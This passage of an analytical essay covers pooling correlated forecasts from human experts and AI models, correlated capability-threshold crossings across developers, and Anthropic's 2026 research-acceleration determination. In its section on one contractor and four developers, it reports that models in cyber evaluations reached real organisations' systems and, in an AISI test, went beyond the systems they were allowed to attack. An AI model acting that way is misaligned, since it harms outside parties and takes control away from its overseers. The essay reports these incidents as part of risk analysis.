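Knowing the original prior isn't always enough. Suppose all five forecasters began at 10%, a report they all read took them to 20%, and each then found private evidence that took her to 30%. Counting the report once and each forecaster's private evidence separately gives 79%. If instead the report took them from 10% to 50%, and each one's private evidence brought her back down to 30%, the pooled answer is 1%. The priors and final forecasts are identical in the two cases, so the person pooling them needs each forecaster to say what she relied on and how far it moved her.

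### Moving the average away from the middle

Some forecasters "extremize" a pooled forecast by pushing the average further from 50%. The table shows that extremizing can be right, but that the average should be pushed away from the prior, which may not be 50%. With a prior of 10%, an average of 30% should move up, even though that brings it closer to 50%.

Ariely, Au and colleagues (2000), in *The Effects of Averaging Subjective Probability Estimates Between and Within Judges*, examined when averaged probabilities are too close to 50%. They drew on two theorems. If the judges' confidence comes from independent sources, then as more judges join, the average becomes a nearly perfect guide to whether a statement is true, but it remains too close to 50%. If the judges all have the same information and differ only by random errors, averaging only removes those errors.

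The data they describe fit this reasonably well. In an earlier study where people probably drew on different knowledge, the average separated true statements from false ones increasingly well as the group grew from 1 to 21 people. In another, where people probably shared the same information, increasing the group from 1 to 60 improved calibration but hardly helped the average tell true statements from false ones. Ariely and colleagues found that two to six judges were enough for a substantial gain. One of the theorems assumes that the midpoint of the scale is neutral, which suits a quiz better than a question about a rare event.

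Kahn gives an example in which two slightly overconfident forecasters say 70% and 80%, with a prior of 50%. If their evidence is independent, the pooled forecast is 88%, above both. With a correlation of 0.95, his formula gives about 74%. (The paper prints 76%, apparently because of a slip in the weights.)

He also simulated ten experts and compared the rules. Treating the experts as independent worked as well as the full model when they were independent, but its accuracy fell steeply as the correlation and the number of experts rose. Simple averages did worse than the full model at low correlations but about as well by a correlation of 0.5. The simulated experts fitted the full model's assumptions exactly, which favoured it, yet averages matched it at correlations that many real panels exceed. That is a decent reason to leave a pooled forecast unadjusted unless the forecasters can point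 to separate evidence.

### Clemen and Winkler's limit

Clemen and Winkler (1985) gave the classic result on dependent advisers in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*. They worked out how many independent sources would leave a decision maker exactly as uncertain as a given number of dependent ones. This number is the effective sample size when the sources are equally good and their errors are bell-shaped, with the same correlation between every pair. They called the resulting upper bounds on the number of equivalent independent sources "remarkably low".

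If forecasters' errors have a correlation of 0.6, a second forecaster adds as much information as 0.25 of an independent one, a third adds 0.11, a fourth 0.06 and a fifth 0.04. It is therefore worth asking a second forecaster but barely worth asking a fifth. *How Many Forecasters Do You Really Have* (Morrison and Schmittlein, 1991) describes the value of an extra correlated expert as "usually very little".

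The formula measures precision, but Clemen and Winkler also considered how much information is worth to a decision-maker. Even an unlimited number of dependent sources can be worth much less than knowing the truth. If all the experts in a field rely on the same few evaluations, a regulator deciding whether to delay a release could consult every one of them and still face a real chance of choosing wrongly.

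### How alike are human experts?

In *Why Are Experts Correlated?*, Broomell and Budescu list correlations between experts' judgments from several studies. In one, 13 managers and sales staff at *Time* magazine each received the same five pieces of information and forecast the number of advertising pages the magazine would sell in a year. Their forecasts had an average correlation of 0.60. Other studies found correlations of 0.76 to 0.79 in medicine, 0.82 to 0.96 in economic modelling and 0.84 to 0.97 in sports forecasting.

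A high correlation between forecasters' estimates limits how much averaging can help. If the 13 forecasters at *Time* were equally good, their average estimates would correlate with the truth only about 1.26 times as strongly as a single forecaster's, by a formula that Broomell and Budescu take from Hogarth. A high correlation doesn't by itself prove that forecasters share mistakes, since experts can also agree because they are right.

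Their own model treats each expert's estimate as a weighted sum of cues, such as test results, plus random error. The correlation between experts' estimates depends most on the correlation between the cues. Suppose two forecasters share no evidence, with one relying on a coding benchmark and the other on a cyber benchmark. If scores on the two benchmarks have a correlation of 0.9 and neither forecaster makes random errors, their forecasts will also have a correlation of 0.9. Random errors with a fifth of the variance of the evidence would lower that to 0.75 but make each forecast worse, so a panel can look diverse because its members are unreliable.

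### Asking the developer's own staff

Developers have also used employee surveys in threshold decisions, and Anthropic has asked its staff how far AI raises their productivity. Employees know things that outsiders can't, because they work with unreleased models every day. But they use the same tools, see the same internal results and hear one another's opinions. If the errors in their answers have a correlation of 0.6 (a guess, though the human panels make it plausible), even 200 employees provide only about as much information as 1.7 independent ones.

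Shared incentives are a further problem. Employees who own shares in the company may lose money if declaring that a model has reached a capability threshold delays its release, which gives them a reason to think the threshold is still some way off. Pride in the model could have the opposite effect. If an incentive biases everyone's answers in the same direction, surveying more people won't correct the average.

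Unanimous answers are especially easy to overrate. Suppose none of 20 surveyed researchers at a company thinks a model could replace a junior colleague. The 95% upper limit on the share of the company's researchers who think it could is then 14%. That limit describes only opinion within the company and doesn't measure the chance that the opinion is wrong.

It makes more sense to treat a staff survey as a single, well-informed source. The developer can make it more useful by reporting the answers by team, since people who do different work see different failures. It can also ask for examples of tasks the model did or couldn't do, which, unlike opinions, an outside reviewer can check.

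### How alike are AI forecasters?

Language models are cheap enough that anyone can ask dozens of them for a forecast. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) tested how much a forecaster gains by asking models from three companies. Spiro gave GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro the same 568 yes-or-no questions from Metaculus, all of which had resolved between 2019 and 2025. Each model saw the question and its background and returned one probability. The error was that probability minus the outcome (1 for yes, 0 for no).

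Errors correlated at 0.82 between GPT-4o and Claude, 0.75 between GPT-4o and Gemini, and 0.74 between Claude and Gemini. Spiro estimates that the three models are equivalent to about 1.3 independent ones, though the usual formula gives 1.2.

The models may have learned some of the answers in training. Spiro flagged the 27% of questions on which all three were nearly certain and right, and without those the average correlation was 0.78 instead of 0.77. This filter misses questions that only one or two of the models remembered, but there is no sign that leakage explains the result. On the remaining 414 questions, the models had Brier scores of 0.21 to 0.25, little or no better than always saying 50%, while the Metaculus crowd scored 0.10. (The comparison is a bit unfair to the models, because the filter removes some of their best forecasts.)

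A more serious problem is that every error includes the outcome itself. Suppose two forecasters know only that 30% of such events happen, and each adds random noise, unrelated to the other's, with a standard deviation of 10 points. By Spiro's measure, their errors would have a correlation of about 0.95, because every event surprises both of them equally. The 0.77 is a fair guide to how little averaging the three models helps, but it exaggerates how much they share beyond the unpredictability of the events. It also doesn't belong in the table for the five forecasters, which uses the correlation between forecasts of events with the same outcome. Spiro compares the 0.77 with correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters, but he took those from earlier work and didn't measure people on the same questions.

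The models' average errors are better evidence of a shared fault. All three overestimated the chance of "yes", by 7 to 14 points, so an average of the three would still be about 11 points too high. People may share some of this bias. On questions that resolved before ChatGPT's release, the models and the human crowd mostly leaned furthest towards "yes" on the same subjects, with a correlation of 0.87 across only five subject areas. The resemblance disappeared on later questions, but a model added to a human panel still may not bring an independent view.

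In *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets*, Begin, Gho and colleagues (2026) had ten copies of Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, trade in a simulated market on which of two answers to a question was right. The copies' errors had a correlation of 0.70, so the ten were worth about 1.4 independent forecasters. The market was right 67.6% of the time and a single copy 70.2%, a difference within the margin of error. Markets with as many as 40 copies did no better.

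The copies could see the market price before they traded, so some of the correlation might have come from copies following one another. But when copies of the model answered separately, the correlation was still 0.59. The correlation between pairs of models from different developers averaged 0.40, which would make ten such models worth about 2.2 independent ones.

Begin and colleagues also traced part of the similarity to preference optimization, a training stage that steers a model towards the answers people prefer. In one 70-billion-parameter model, this stage raised the correlation from 0.47 to 0.75. It also raised accuracy from 68% to 78%, so developers have little reason to skip it.

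These questions came from TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, and none concerned future events. Models that learned from similar text are especially likely to make the same mistakes on such a test, so I would not be surprised if copies of a model were somewhat less alike on real forecasting questions.

Studies of other tasks have found similar results. *Judgement in the Age of Jev* (2026) cites a study by Kohli in which nine AI judges from seven families of models assessed whether one sentence follows from another. Together, the nine provided about as much information as two independent votes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Kim, Garg and colleagues compared 71 models on a multiple-choice test with three wrong answers per question. When two models were both wrong, they picked the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance.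 More accurate models made more similar errors, even when they came from different companies, so using better models may not make a panel more varied.

### Is it only that some questions are hard?

Jo and colleagues warn that forecasters can look dependent just because they find the same questions hard, and this warning applies to most of these studies. Begin and colleagues, for example, observe that their copies fail together on hard questions and succeed together on easy ones.

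Question difficulty probably doesn't fully explain the correlation. On the same questions, copies of one model were clearly more alike than models from different developers, which difficulty alone would not produce. Preference optimization also raised the correlation when the questions stayed the same. On a leaderboard of 451 mostly open models, Jo and colleagues found that models grouped by developer in a way that difficulty did not account for.

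The correction can also hide real dependence, as it may have done with OpenAI's models. Jo and colleagues saw this with 40 random forests, a simple type of prediction program, built from the same data. The forests were alike by design but seemed unrelated until Jo and colleagues added other kinds of program. The researchers also prove that a sufficiently flexible baseline can explain away any correlation.

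When pooling forecasts, the fact that forecasters tend to be wrong on the same questions matters more than the reason. Suppose half the questions are easy and half are hard, and five models are each right on 90% of the easy ones and 50% of the hard ones, with otherwise independent errors. Each model is then right 70% of the time overall. If all five give the same answer to a yes-or-no question, treating them as independent 70% forecasters gives a 98.6% probability that they are right. Accounting for the mix of easy and hard questions lowers this to 95%. If the question is known to be hard, the probability is 50%, so their agreement provides no evidence about the answer.

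Jo and colleagues are right that a correlation doesn't prove that models copied one another or share a flaw in training. This matters to anyone deciding whether to pay for models from more companies, since diversity won't help with a question that is hard for all of them. But that point is no reason to trust a unanimous panel on a threshold question, which will usually be hard for every model.

### Getting more out of a panel

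The easiest remedy is to collect everyone's estimate before anyone sees another's, as the IDEA protocol does, and the organisers should keep those first figures. If the estimates of a five-person panel ranged from 10% to 50% before discussion and from 28% to 32% after it, the discussion may well have improved the forecast, but the later estimates should not be counted as five independent forecasts of about 30%.

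Hogarth's analysis, as Broomell and Budescu describe it, favours adding an expert who lowers the average correlation in the group over one who simply has the best record. Suppose one forecaster's estimates have a correlation of 0.6 with the truth. Averaging them with those of an equally accurate colleague, whose estimates have a correlation of 0.9 with hers, raises the correlation with the truth to 0.62. Averaging them instead with those of an outsider, whose estimates have a correlation of only 0.5 with the truth but 0.3 with hers, raises it to 0.68. For a threshold forecast, the outsider might be someone who audits the company's real work.

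When the forecasters are AI models, the obvious way to make their errors less correlated is to use models from different developers. Begin and colleagues also gave ten copies of one model different roles, such as sceptic or domain expert, which lowered the correlation from 0.60 to 0.44 with no apparent loss of accuracy. Making the models' answers more random is a poor substitute. At a high randomness setting, the correlation fell to 0.21, so ten copies counted as 3.4 independent forecasters, but each copy's accuracy fell from about 70% to 62%. The effective number of forecasters measures only how independent the errors are, so an organiser has to check accuracy as well.

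The organiser can't learn from either step which evidence the forecasters share. *Combining Overlapping Information* analyses how a decision maker should pool experts whose information overlaps, but any such method needs a record of what was shared. A useful entry might read: "I started at 10% based on past announcements. The developer's published scores raised my forecast to 20%, and a conversation with one of its testers raised it to 30%." If four other forecasters also cite the published scores, the organiser counts those scores once. She should also ask whether they all spoke to the same tester. If she can't find out, it is safer to leave the pooled forecast at 30%.

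## What is the chance that one developer, or all of them, will meet a threshold?

AI developers buy similar chips, read the same research, hire from one another and sometimes pay the same contractors to test their models. If one of them meets a threshold this year, the others may be more likely to meet it too. A probability for each developer is therefore not enough to work out the chance that at least one of them, or all of them, will meet the threshold.

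Suppose five developers each have a 20% chance of crossing a capability threshold in the coming year. If the outcomes are independent, the chance that none of them crosses is 0.8⁵ = 33%, so the chance that at least one does is 67%. The chance that all five do is 0.2⁵ = 0.03%. If a single cause decides all five outcomes, the developers cross together or not at all, so the chance that at least one crosses and the chance that all five cross are both 20%.

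The expected number of crossings is 5 × 0.2 = 1, whether or not the outcomes are independent. If crossings tend to happen in the same year, more years have none and a few have several, so at least one crossing becomes less likely and all five become more likely.

### The Fréchet bounds

The Fréchet bounds give the full range of possible values for the chance that at least one developer, or all of them, will meet the threshold, given each developer's individual chance. The chance that at least one meets it is no lower than the highest individual chance and no higher than the sum of the chances, or 1 if the sum is larger. The chance that all of them meet it is no higher than the lowest individual chance and no lower than the sum of the chances minus (n − 1), or zero if that is negative, where n is the number of developers.

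If five developers each have a 20% chance of meeting a threshold, the chance that at least one meets it can be anywhere from 20% to 100%, and the chance that all five do can be anywhere from 0% to 20%. The chance of at least one reaches 100% only if no two developers ever meet the threshold together. This could happen if they were competing for a supply of chips that only one of them could win, and the winner was sure to meet the threshold. Real developers probably have more reasons to succeed together than to exclude one another, so the chance of at least one is more likely to lie between 20%, the figure for perfect dependence, and 67%, the figure for independence.

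The bounds also work for unequal chances. If the five developers have chances of 40%, 20%, 20%, 10% and 10%, the chance of at least one crossing the threshold is between 40% and 100%, and the chance of all five crossing it is at most 10%. A forecaster can therefore use the leading developer's chance as a quick lower limit on the chance that at least one developer reaches a dangerous capability.

Srivastava applies the same bounds to safeguards within one company. If one safeguard fails 10% of the time and another 20%, multiplying gives a 2% chance that both fail, but the true chance could be anywhere from 0% to 10%. He treats two safeguards as possibly correlated unless someone has tested the system with both weakened.

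### A model with one shared factor

A range of 20% to 67% is too wide for many decisions. A forecaster can narrow it with a one-factor model, in which each developer's outcome depends partly on a factor that all the developers share and partly on circumstances specific to that developer.

Each developer gets a progress score for the year. The scores follow a normal curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A developer crosses the threshold if its score is above 0.84, because 20% of the curve lies above that point. The score is

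√ρ × M + √(1 − ρ) × E.

M is the shared factor, such as how well a new training technique works. E is the developer's private factor, such as its management or luck. Both follow the same normal curve as the score, and the private factors are independent of M and of one another. The squared weights add up to 1, so the score keeps its standard deviation of 1. Any two developers share only M, which gives their scores a correlation of ρ.

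If M is known to have the value m, a developer crosses when its private factor makes up the remaining distance to 0.84. The chance of this is

p(m) = Φ[(√ρ × m − 0.84)/√(1 − ρ)],

where Φ(x) is the share of the normal curve below x. With ρ = 0.5, the formula simplifies to Φ(m − 1.19). Once M is fixed, the outcomes are independent, so the chance of at least one crossing is 1 − (1 − p)⁵ and the chance of five is p⁵.

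| Shared factor M | Chance for each developer | At least one crosses | All five cross |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 (a slow year) | 1.4% | 7% | almost 0% |
| 0 (an average year) | 12% | 46% | 0.002% |
| 1 (a fast year) | 42% | 94% | 1.4% |
| 2 (a very fast year) | 79% | over 99.9% | 31% |

The forecaster doesn't know M, so the last step is to average each column over all possible values of M, weighted by the normal curve. Each developer's chance comes back to 20%, as it should. The chance that at least one crosses the threshold is about 49%, and the chance that all five do is about 2.4%. M exceeds 1.5 in only one year in 15, but those years account for about four-fifths of the 2.4%.

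### Guessing the correlation

The weakness of the model is that somebody has to guess ρ. Developers have announced too few crossings for anyone to estimate it from the record, and the answers depend on it heavily:

| Correlation ρ | At least one crosses | All five cross | Chance that a second developer crosses, given that one particular developer has |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 67% | 0.03% | 20% |
| 0.2 | 60% | 0.4% | 28% |
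| 0.5 | 49% | 2.4% | 44% |
| 0.8 | 37% | 7.4% | 65% |
| 1 | 20% | 20% | 100% |

A forecaster can use the last column to guess the correlation between two developers' progress scores, which few people have an opinion about. She can ask herself what chance she would give Google of crossing this year if she learned only that OpenAI would. If her answer is about 44%, she should use a correlation of 0.5, not the correlation between the yes-or-no outcomes, which is only about 0.3 in that case.

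She can continue in the same way for the other developers. At a correlation of 0.5, the chance that a third developer crosses the threshold given that two have is 57%, rising to 66% for a fourth given three and 72% for a fifth given four. Multiplying 20%, 44%, 57%, 66% and 72% again gives a 2.4% chance that all five cross. If one of these conditional chances looks wrong to her, she has a reason to change the model.

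Even a correct correlation between each pair of developers doesn't determine the chance that all five will cross the threshold. Suppose there is a 6.9% chance of a breakthrough that takes every developer over the threshold, and that without one, each developer has an independent 14.1% chance of crossing it. Each developer's overall chance is still 20%, and if one developer crosses, the chance that a particular other one does too is still 44%. But the chance that all five cross is now 6.9%, almost three times the one-factor figure, and the chance that at least one does is 56%.

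A model with a normally distributed shared factor makes extreme joint outcomes rarer than a model with a sudden breakthrough does, and the problem is worse for unlikely events. If each developer has a 1% chance of crossing the threshold and the correlation is still 0.5, the chance that a second crosses given that one has is only 13%. That may be far too low if the most likely way to cross is through a discovery that everyone can copy within weeks. A forecaster can run both models and report the range. She might also drop the assumption that every pair of developers is equally correlated, since two that use the same contractor or train on the same supplier's data probably have more in common than other pairs.

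### "At least one" or "all"

For a dangerous capability, the relevant probability is usually that at least one developer will meet the threshold. If a single developer's model can help someone make a biological weapon, the danger exists even if the others are years behind. For a safety requirement, the relevant probability is usually that all developers will meet it, because attackers can choose the one with the weakest safeguards.

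Positive dependence lowers the chance that at least one developer reaches a dangerous capability and raises the chance that all of them meet a safety requirement. Suppose each of five developers has a 90% chance of meeting the requirement. The chance that all five meet it is 59% under independence and 71% in the one-factor model with a correlation of 0.5. (The Fréchet bounds are 50% and 90%.) Assuming independence is therefore pessimistic in both cases.

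The exception is the chance that all five developers fail at once. With a 10% chance of failure each, this is 1 in 100,000 if failures are independent, but about 0.6%, or 1 in 170, in the one-factor model. A government that plans to switch to another developer's model if one proves unsafe should look at this figure. If it multiplies the separate chances, it will underestimate the risk, because a single flaw could disable all five models.

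### Three biological warnings in ten weeks

The timing of biological-risk decisions in 2025 suggests that different developers' decisions had common causes. Anthropic announced its precautionary safeguards for Claude Opus 4 on 22 May (Crouse, 2025, *Anthropic Future-Proofs New AI Model With Rigorous Safety Rules*). On 17 July, OpenAI released ChatGPT agent and treated it as High in biology and chemistry, also as a precaution. On 1 August, Google published its *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (2025). Citing the card, The Decoder reported that the model might have reached an "early warning alert threshold" for helping people with few resources develop chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

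All three dates fall within 71 days. If each company had been equally likely to act on any day of 2024 or 2025, independently of the others, the chance of three dates this close together would have been about 3%. (The formula is 3r² − 2r³, where r is 71 days divided by the length of the period.) If they could have acted only in 2025, the chance would have been about 10%. These figures somewhat exaggerate the evidence that the companies' timing was linked, because people noticed the cluster before calculating the odds. The three steps also differed, since Anthropic and OpenAI applied stronger safeguards while Google reported an alert that is meant to come before the dangerous level.

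The three companies all said at about the same time that they could not rule out the dangerous ability in their models, but none claimed to have proved it was there. The models may have become more capable at about the same rate because the companies used similar training methods. The companies' tests may also have become too easy at the same time, so that none of them could rule the danger out. Or Anthropic's announcement may have made it easier for the others to be cautious.

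One company's step was evidence about the others' abilities if the models really had improved together, but only about what the others would announce if the companies were following one another. The dates alone can't show which happened. A small trial that summer found no clear benefit to laboratory novices from the same three companies' models, which leaves open the possibility that all three companies were too cautious.

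### One contractor and four developers

A clearer case of a common cause came in 2026, when models from four developers reached the systems of real organisations during tests run by the security company Irregular. Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026) describes Irregular as a startup that the top AI labs trust to evaluate their most advanced systems. It builds simulated company networks and measures how well models can attack them.

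Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed the first cases on 30 July. Anthropic had told its models in the prompt that they had no internet access, but the test machines were connected. OpenAI (2026) disclosed a similar case on 4 August and attributed it to a misconfigured testing environment. Meta disclosed its case the next day, according to Claims Journal's *Meta AI Model Hacks Another Company During Testing* (2026). Google confirmed its case in September. On 18 September, according to The Business Times' *Google joins OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta in disclosing AI hacks*, Irregular confirmed that the breaches at all four developers were part of the same issue.

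Suppose a forecaster gave each of the four developers a 5% chance of such an incident in 2026. If she assumed independence, she would put the chance that all four would have one at about 6 in a million. If she knew that they all used one contractor, and thought there was a 5% chance of a fault there that would affect every client, she would put it at about 5%. Assuming independence would therefore make her estimate about 8,000 times too low, even though her forecast for each developer is the same in both cases.

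The disclosures also shouldn't be counted as four independent signs that developers are losing control of their models. Constantin (2026), in *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart*, argues that a single misconfigured environment is better evidence of how the companies manage a supplier than of what the models can do. This is mostly right, but the fault caused breaches only because the models could exploit real systems. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* notes that one of the affected sites lacked several common protections, so most leading models could easily break into it. The developers therefore had a contractor in common, and their models had a similar level of ability.

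Irregular and Anthropic give different accounts of how narrow the common cause was. Irregular traces the issue to one test scenario, in which a fictional company's name turned out to match a real web domain. Anthropic describes three scenarios, only one of which involved a matching name. All three involved unintended internet access, so that is more likely to be the shared fault.

Factors specific to each developer still affected what happened. Irregular found that incidents occurred in fewer than 1 in 10,000 of its advanced simulations, and Anthropic found six affected runs among the 141,006 it first reviewed. At Anthropic's rate, a developer with 50,000 runs would have an 88% chance of at least one incident if the runs were independent. They weren't quite independent, since four of the six affected runs were in the same scenario. So once the environment has a fault, an incident that is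 rare in any single run can become likely for every client over many runs.

Replacing the contractor would not make the developers' results independent. OpenAI's August post also describes a July test by AISI in which models from OpenAI and another developer went beyond the systems they were allowed to attack. AISI had deliberately connected the test to the internet but had not told the models how they could use the connection. Here too, one organisation's choices affected more than one developer.

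Developers may use results from the same outside testers when they decide whether a model has crossed a threshold. A fault in the testing environment could make every client's model look too weak or too strong. The developers' conclusions would then be more closely correlated than their models' abilities.

### When one crossing should change the other forecasts

At a correlation of 0.5, learning that one developer will cross the threshold raises the chance for each of the others from 20% to 44%. The chance that at least one of the other four crosses rises to 78%, and the chance that all four do rises from 3% to 12%. If one developer does not cross during the year, the chance for another falls to 14%. If four do not cross, the chance for the fifth falls to 8%.

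These updates happen because the first crossing is evidence about the shared factor. The other forecasts should therefore change a lot if the crossing resulted from more computing power or a published training method, but only a little if it depended on a secret technique or private data. A forecaster might be 60% sure that the other developers have access to whatever made the difference. If she would raise a second developer's chance of crossing from 20% to 55% with that access, and leave it at 20% without it, her new forecast is 0.6 × 0.55 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 41%.

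She should update less if she already expected the news. If she was 90% sure before the announcement that the first developer had the ability, her forecast for the second should already have been 0.9 × 44% + 0.1 × 14% = 41%, and the announcement raises it only to 44%. OpenAI's classification of Astra was partly expected, because the company had given a warning more than three weeks earlier.

A developer's announcement that its model has crossed a threshold is also weaker evidence than an actual crossing. If the prior chance of a crossing was 20%, then at the declaration rates used earlier (80% if the model has crossed, 10% if it hasn't), a declaration is true two times out of three. The chance that the second developer's model has the ability then rises to about 34%, rather than the 44% that would follow from a known crossing. A precautionary determination usually justifies an even smaller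 update, because the developer is claiming less.

A forecaster can have reason to raise the odds that a second developer's model will have an ability without raising the odds that the developer will announce it. Astra's classification was some evidence that Anthropic's models would soon have similar cyber skills, but Anthropic's policy no longer covered cybersecurity, so the company had no equivalent threshold to declare. Conversely, if several developers rely on the same faulty test, one declaration can make others more likely without providing any evidence about the models.

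A forecaster can judge which developers an update applies to by checking whether they share a supplier, as in the Irregular incidents. After Anthropic's disclosure on 30 July, she had good reason to expect similar news from Irregular's other clients, and much less reason to expect it from a developer that had never used the company. She could not have got the full list by asking, since *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more* (Martin, 2026) reported on 7 August that the company declined to say whether other clients were affected. Google had probably known for more than a week by then, because Irregular had notified the developers in late July, but the public found out only in September.

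The same disclosure should have lowered her forecast of new incidents from this source, because Irregular disabled the affected test and added safeguards, which benefited every client. When failures share a cause, one developer's failure can be a warning about the others until somebody fixes that cause. After the fix, the clients may be safer than they were before the problem was discovered.

Finally, the 44% applies only if the forecaster has learned nothing else, including how much of the year has passed. If the first developer crosses in January, the others have eleven months to follow. But if it crosses in mid-December and nobody else has announced anything, the second developer has little time left, and its chance of crossing before the deadline may be well below the original 20%. Its chance of crossing in the following year should still go up.

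## Had Anthropic met its research-acceleration threshold by November 2026?

On 10 November 2026, Anthropic announced in a share prospectus that it had met the threshold in its safety policy for AI that speeds up AI research. The day before, it had written that its newest released model did not meet that threshold. METR had just spent eleven weeks studying Anthropic's internal data and concluded that the company's models were improving about twice as fast as before, which is almost exactly the threshold. The case is awkward for a forecaster because the best estimate is so close to the threshold and rests on a few models and one index, and because the public can't see most of the evidence.

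### Two years of progress in one

*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes Anthropic's policy, which gives two ways to meet the threshold. A single model could meet it if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. Anthropic does not think that Claude Mythos 5.2, its newest released model, is close to that. The company as a whole could also meet it if its progress sped up enough, and Anthropic used this second route in November.

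To meet the threshold, Anthropic must "observe or expect" a doubling of its pace, so that one year brings the progress that would take two years "at baseline". It must also be plausible that automated research or engineering, rather than more staff or computing power, accounts for a substantial part of the doubling. Finally, even greater acceleration must seem likely if the trend continues.

Anthropic compares its pace of progress with two baselines: the pace it would expect without significant help from AI, and the fastest pace it has observed over an extended period without such help. The policy says that doubling the pace of progress "is not the same idea" as doubling researchers' productivity. Suppose AI makes researchers 12 times as fast at half of the work but does not speed up the other half, such as waiting for experiments to run. The work then takes 1/2 + 1/24 = 54% of the time it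 used to, so progress is only about 1.8 times as fast.

Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research was fairly new in this form. Its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists the update among the policy changes since the previous report.

### From "less than 2" to "met"

In the public version of that August report, Anthropic wrote that AI was speeding up its research, but not yet by a factor of 2. It was fairly confident that a speed-up in 2025 had come from other causes, but believed that its models had since become a key reason the faster trends continued.

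Anthropic was less sure in the private version, which METR read. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the company's central estimate was just below 2, and that it thought this figure more likely too high than too low. But the company added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the report's leading indicators. "Less than 2" was accurate, but few readers would have guessed that the figure was so close to 2. METR judged that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

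In its original prospectus, filed on 26 October, Anthropic warned investors that it might not notice a significant acceleration until after it had happened. In an amendment on 2 November, the company admitted that this had already occurred and wrote that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

METR published two documents on 5 November. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. METR (2026) had reviewed the same section of the February risk report in May. The second November document, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), covers the company's progress up to the autumn.

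Four days later, Anthropic wrote in the system card for Mythos 5.2 that it did not consider the model to have met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". On 10 November, in a second amendment to the prospectus, it said it had determined that the threshold was met. It based this on its overall rate of progress and its expectations for future models, not on what it had observed from current ones. It also removed a statement that it had not designated any current model as exceeding the threshold.

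The two November statements are compatible because the system card covers one model and the determination covers the company. The determination also differs from the precautionary one for Claude Opus 4 in 2025, when Anthropic could not rule out that the model had crossed a threshold. In November Anthropic claimed that a threshold had been crossed, but did not attribute the crossing to any existing model.

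### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

METR worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, with the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR* (2026). It accepted no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models. METR's researchers held about 15 interviews. They also saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, figures on training compute and headcount, internal surveys, records of how much code the company and some of its research teams produced, and Anthropic's forecasts for a future model. Anthropic refused a few requests.

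The main measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. METR found that the scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they had before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

Overall, METR thinks Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did from March 2024 to October 2025, but would not be surprised if the true factor were closer to 1.3 or 3. It is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration.

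It guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. If the company is improving at 1.9 times its old rate, AI would contribute 0.72 of the extra 0.9, and without that contribution the rate would be about 1.2 times the old one. METR regards the 80% as very uncertain and thinks that other causes probably played a large part in late 2025. The exact share hardly matters for the threshold, because even at 50%, AI would still plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling.

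### The chance that the factor is at least 2

To turn METR's interval into a probability, a forecaster can fit a lognormal curve, which is a curve that becomes bell-shaped when plotted on a logarithmic scale. It suits ratios, because it treats doubling and halving as steps of equal size. A 95% interval spans 3.92 standard deviations, so the standard deviation on the log scale is

ln(2.8/1.5)/3.92 = 0.159.

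If the curve is centred on METR's estimate of 1.9, the chance that the true factor is at least 2 is

1 − Φ[ln(2/1.9)/0.159] = 1 − Φ(0.32) ≈ 37%.

The estimate of 1.9 is below the middle of METR's interval of 1.5 to 2.8, even on a log scale, where the midpoint is √(1.5 × 2.8) = 2.05. A plain lognormal curve therefore can't match both the estimate and the interval. A curve centred at 2.05 gives a 56% chance, while one that keeps its median at 1.9 and has a different width on each side gives 40%.

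The forecaster derived 37% and 56% from METR's confidence interval by choosing the shape of the curve and assuming she knew nothing beforehand, so neither figure is METR's own probability. The interval also leaves out some of the METR researchers' uncertainty. They had read evidence that isn't in the index, and their own range was wider, from 1.3 to 3.

METR did not say what probability that range covers, but this makes little difference here. A lognormal curve fitted to the range gives a chance of about 48% whether a forecaster treats it as an 80% or a 95% interval. The threshold is so near the central estimate that extra uncertainty only pushes the probability closer to 50%, so the result depends mainly on where the central estimate lies.

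| Central estimate of the factor | Where it comes from | Chance that the factor is at least 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.4 | METR's estimate when it includes all developers' models | 1% |
| 1.7 | Anthropic's system card for Claude Haiku 5.5 | 15% |
| 1.9 | METR's main estimate | 37% |
| 1.97 | A leading indicator in the private August report | 46% |
| 2.05 | Geometric midpoint of METR's interval | 56% |

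The last column applies the spread of METR's interval to every row, so it shows only how much the answer depends on the central estimate. The 1.97 is for July, whereas METR's 1.9 covers the year to October.

### Few models, one index and a disputed baseline

According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR said its figure of 1.9 was higher than the 1.7 in the Haiku 5.5 card because it had included newer, unreleased models. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* gives their codenames as Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4. Anthropic finished training them in July, August to September, and September to October, respectively.

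Recent models strongly influence a short trend. Suppose a year of progress at the old rate adds 10 points to the index, Anthropic's models gained 19 points in the past year, and a forecaster draws a line from the first model to the last. If the last score is 2 points too high, the true gain is 17 points and the factor falls from 1.9 to 1.7. METR's fitted line uses all the models, so it is less sensitive to one score, but it still has only about a year of data after the change.

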